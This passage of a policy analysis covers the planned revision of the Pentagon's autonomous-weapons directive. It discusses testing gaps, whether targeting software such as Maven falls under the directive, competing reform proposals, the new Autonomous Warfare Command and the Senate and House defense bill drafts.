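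The delay could affect other rules. Once the new guidance is out, the Secretary must bring all the department's relevant policies into line with the memorandum and review them annually. The AI test manual is presumably one of these policies, and it has no other known deadline for revision.

Officials have said little about what they plan to change. In June an unnamed defense official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This repeats an old misreading of the directive that the Congressional Research Service (2026) had corrected three months earlier. The official may have meant to describe practice, but that claim is also hard to reconcile with the automatic mode of the Navy's Phalanx gun. If the new text required a person in the loop, it would prohibit weapons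 that the 2023 text allows.

Horowitz writes in an assessment of the memorandum, co-written with Nguyen, that people already expected another update and that it could make the directive easier for the public to understand. The official's statement is a good argument for making the directive clearer. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

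Senator Gallego was more worried. In a letter to Hegseth, he questioned whether the 90-day deadline left time to analyze the risks, and he had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him about a week later, in mid-June. He was particularly concerned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting allied troops or civilians, so that the ally would stop letting American forces use its bases. Ordinary tests with decoys and jamming might not reveal this weakness, because they mostly show whether an enemy can make a weapon miss. Testers would also have to try to make the weapon attack allied troops or civilians.

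### What 90 days could change

The previous rewrite took at least eight months. Horowitz was publicly discussing the need for one in May 2022, and Hicks signed it in January 2023.

A small team could still fix some of the directive's gaps in 90 days, because those gaps call for decisions more than research. The department could define "urgent military need", the condition for a waiver, and name the person who decides whether an update has changed a weapon enough to need a new review. But 90 days is too short to develop dependable tests for learned models or work out what error rates to accept for each kind of weapon.

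Jack Shanahan's June warning about speed without proper testing was about AI systems, and he does not appear to have said publicly what the department could do well in 90 days. His warning applies to the revision if the new text shortens testing, but applies less if the text only cuts the time a request waits for a signature.

Wood and Hamilton explain that shorter paperwork would not solve most of the problem, because companies can sometimes retrain a model faster than testers can check it. If review starts only when a weapon is ready for troops, a fault found then may also affect every later version that engineers have built on the faulty one.

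Wood and Hamilton propose putting legal and military advisers inside defense companies so that evidence for the review accumulates during development. This resembles GAO's recommendation to involve testers early, but the advisers would give input only at the company's discretion. They might catch a fault while it was cheap to fix, but they could not make the company fix it. Wood and Hamilton present the lack of added oversight as an advantage, and it probably would make companies more willing to take part.

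Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new technology can make an AI policy out of date within six months, which is a reason to review the directive every year. But a weapon may take years to develop, so if the department changed the text every year, officials could approve a weapon's development under one set of requirements and judge it for fielding under another. Frequent changes would help Congress in one respect, because the department would have to explain each one.

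### Is targeting software a weapon?

Much of the public debate about the revision concerns what the directive should cover, and the Maven Smart System is a useful test case. In the Iran campaign, it helped commanders identify targets, rank them and choose weapons, though the official who spoke to NOTUS maintained that people made the critical decisions.

Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a model that ranks targets for a person can count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. But Maven is a separate platform that serves many weapons and fires none itself. The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", so it probably doesn't cover Maven. In that case, neither the senior review nor the directive's testing requirements apply to Maven.

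CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that this leaves out where the important decision is made. If software assigns targets to hundreds of drones, the software does the selecting that the directive's definition depends on, and each drone only carries out its assignment. Their main example is Ukraine, which uses about 400 types of drones and coordinates them with a system called Delta. They estimate that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war there.

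They would extend the definition to any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or in the software that commands the munition. Maven as commanders used it in Iran would still not be autonomous under this definition if people approved the strikes. CSIS also acknowledges that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting and does not direct thousands of drones in real time.

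But Bondar and Mande describe the effect of their proposal much more broadly, writing that the directive would then cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include Maven, and arguably a program that schedules tanker aircraft for a bombing raid. Under the broad version, officials could have so many systems to classify that they paid little attention to any of them. The narrow version would be easier to apply but would miss software whose suggestions people almost always accept.

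Just Security argues for smaller changes, such as specifying how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group". This could affect weapons that receive their targets from Maven. Suppose an officer approves a Maven list of 200 mobile air-defense vehicles, and drones then search for them. If the whole list counts as a specific group, the drones need no senior review. If the group includes only vehicles that scouts are still watching, the drones become autonomous weapons once they search for vehicles that have moved. It may also be unclear who is responsible if a drone then makes an unlawful attack, because the officer approved a target in a different place.

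The other proposed change would require the department to state which category AI agents belong in. Companies are developing agents that would plan and carry out several steps of an operation, and Just Security finds it unclear how the current categories apply to them. It does not argue for a particular category. If the department decided that Maven is a planning tool and left it outside the directive, the only effect would be to make that decision public.

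The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill addresses Maven most clearly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would have the department write or revise guidelines for AI that helps plan operations, develop targets, match weapons to them or recommend attacks. The Senate committee's draft would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks unless people exercise appropriate levels of judgment.

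| Rule or proposal | Does it cover Maven as used in Iran? | Would it cover software that sent drones to attack with no one approving? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 directive | Probably not | Arguably, if the software counts as part of a weapon |
| CSIS, formal definition | No, if people approved the strikes | Yes |
| CSIS, broader description | Yes | Yes |
| Just Security | The department would have to decide | The department would have to decide |
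| House committee draft | Yes | Yes |
| Senate committee draft | Yes, when people use it to plan attacks | Yes |

If Maven came under the directive, the three senior officials would not necessarily have to review it, because the department could classify it as semi-autonomous. The directive's testing requirements would still become binding, and testers could use them to run tests with deliberately planted outdated records, like the one behind the Minab school strike.

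Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the House provision would be a "big change". He thinks traditional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise. AI may account for the same factors, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favored congressional oversight but worried that lawmakers would loosen the restrictions too slowly as the technology improved.

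A hearing in Washington on September 16 dealt with a related problem. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the concern that people cannot verify targets as fast as AI produces them. Most of these definitions depend on whether a person selected or approved the target. If an officer has only a few seconds to approve each one, a system can meet the definition of semi-autonomous while the software makes nearly all the choices. A new definition would not solve this unless testers also measured how often people caught the software's mistakes.

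### New buyers and faster approvals

While an update to the directive was pending, Hegseth changed who buys and uses the weapons it covers. None of the changes is known to have removed the powers of the test agencies, the operational test office or the officials named in the directive, but it is unclear who would test weapons under the new arrangements and who could refuse to approve them.

*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that around the beginning of July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single "direct reporting portfolio manager" for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems. The "new oversight" in the article's headline means management rather than independent review, because the manager's job is to deliver drones. A single manager could still help testers, for example by requiring every supplier to hand over the same kinds of test data. It is unclear whether the manager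 can reject a drone because of its test results.

On September 30 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston counts as the military's 12th combatant command (*Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, 2026). Combatant commands direct forces in operations, while the services normally recruit, train and equip those forces. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" as well.

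A planning team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. Its chief executive is Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and he reports directly to Hegseth. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo of November 30 with these dates:

| Step | Due |
| --- | --- |
| Send instructions to the forces, and direct the services on careers in robotics | December 4, 2026 |
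| Confer with Congress on powers to buy equipment and act like a service | December 31, 2026 |
| Nominate the first permanent commander | January 7, 2027 |
| Begin operating | October 1, 2027 |

In the memo, West and his deputy describe the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", meaning spending less on an attack or defense than the enemy does. Vincent's account of the memo does not mention testing or anyone with the power to reject a weapon.

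If the command gets the power to buy weapons, it will decide which ones it needs, pay for them and use them. It might also make the first decision on whether a weapon needs senior review, as the services do now. Combining these jobs could shorten the time between a unit's complaint and a repair. But the command would need its own test agency or an agreement to use the services' test agencies.

The command needs legislation, but West and his deputy wrote that if Congress does not act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could then give the command some powers to buy weapons before lawmakers decide who should test them.

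The planned spending makes this more urgent. According to CSIS, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced the Replicator drone program, started in late 2025 with $225 million. The department requested about $54 billion for it in fiscal 2027, roughly 240 times as much. In the same request, the department proposed cutting the operational test office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, although the new law requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office.

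**Revised targeting doctrine.** The department also reportedly revised its doctrine on choosing targets to give AI a larger role, but the evidence is weak. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a June article on a Russian website that receives state funding, summarizes a Bloomberg report on internal documents. Its headline, "The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing strike targets in future wars," makes a stronger claim than the summary itself. Doctrine guides how commanders and their staffs work and does not set test standards for software. If the revised doctrine does encourage them to rely more on AI, testing systems like Maven becomes more important, whether or not the directive covers those systems.

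**Counter-drone weapons.** On October 2, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reported an order to speed up defenses against drones. A spokesperson for the task force in charge said the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy". In November Hegseth issued a corrected version of recent counter-drone guidance, probably the same order. The guidance was meant to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding these weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

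Speed matters because troops without a defense against enemy drones are already in danger. But many counter-drone weapons fall under the directive's exemption for supervised defenses, so tests are the main check on whether a counter-drone gun can distinguish an enemy drone from a friendly one or a small civilian aircraft. Many also cost too little to fall under the testing laws unless the operational test office lists them. It is unclear whether Hegseth's guidance shortens their tests or only the wait for a decision.

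### What Congress might write into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill on June 10, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. If the draft became law, Hegseth could no longer abolish the senior review by rewriting the directive. The table compares the draft, as the Arms Control Association describes it, with the directive's 2023 text.

| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate committee's draft |
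| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels", with no definition | The same phrase, with a list of controls that systems must have |
| Control during an attack | The weapon stops or asks for instructions if it cannot stay within its limits | Operators can supervise the system, intervene and take manual control |
| Senior review | Department policy | The same review, required by law |
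| Waivers | The Deputy Secretary can grant them for urgent military need | No change described |
| Testing | The operational test office advises on reviews but has no vote | The office must ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts |

The Senate draft's controls might rule out a munition like the tank hunter that searches alone when the enemy jams its radio, because operators could not intervene, unless its automatic time limit counted as a way to end the attack. The 2023 directive lets officials approve such a munition even though no one can call it back. The committee otherwise supports autonomous weapons and wants the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it may not have intended to rule this one out.

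NOTUS reports that the draft would also require the department to give Congress details of its AI safety testing that the existing annual report does not cover. The draft would give the operational test office a stronger role, but the office would need far more staff for this than the proposed budget could support. It also prohibits using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not prohibit using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

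The House committee approved its version on June 5, the day Trump signed the memorandum. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the department, which would update the directive after considering many of the same issues. Nguyen, the former NSA official, suggested that Congress write the revised weapons rules into law after the department issues them. That would let lawmakers use the department's technical work, but if the revision weakened the senior review, they would start from the weaker text.

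The Senate bill had not reached the floor in mid-June, and Congress was still considering safeguards in late October. The November 30 memo also left open whether Congress would pass legislation for the new command, which the Senate committee had included in its draft. If the final act leaves out the senior review, the department will remain free to change that review.
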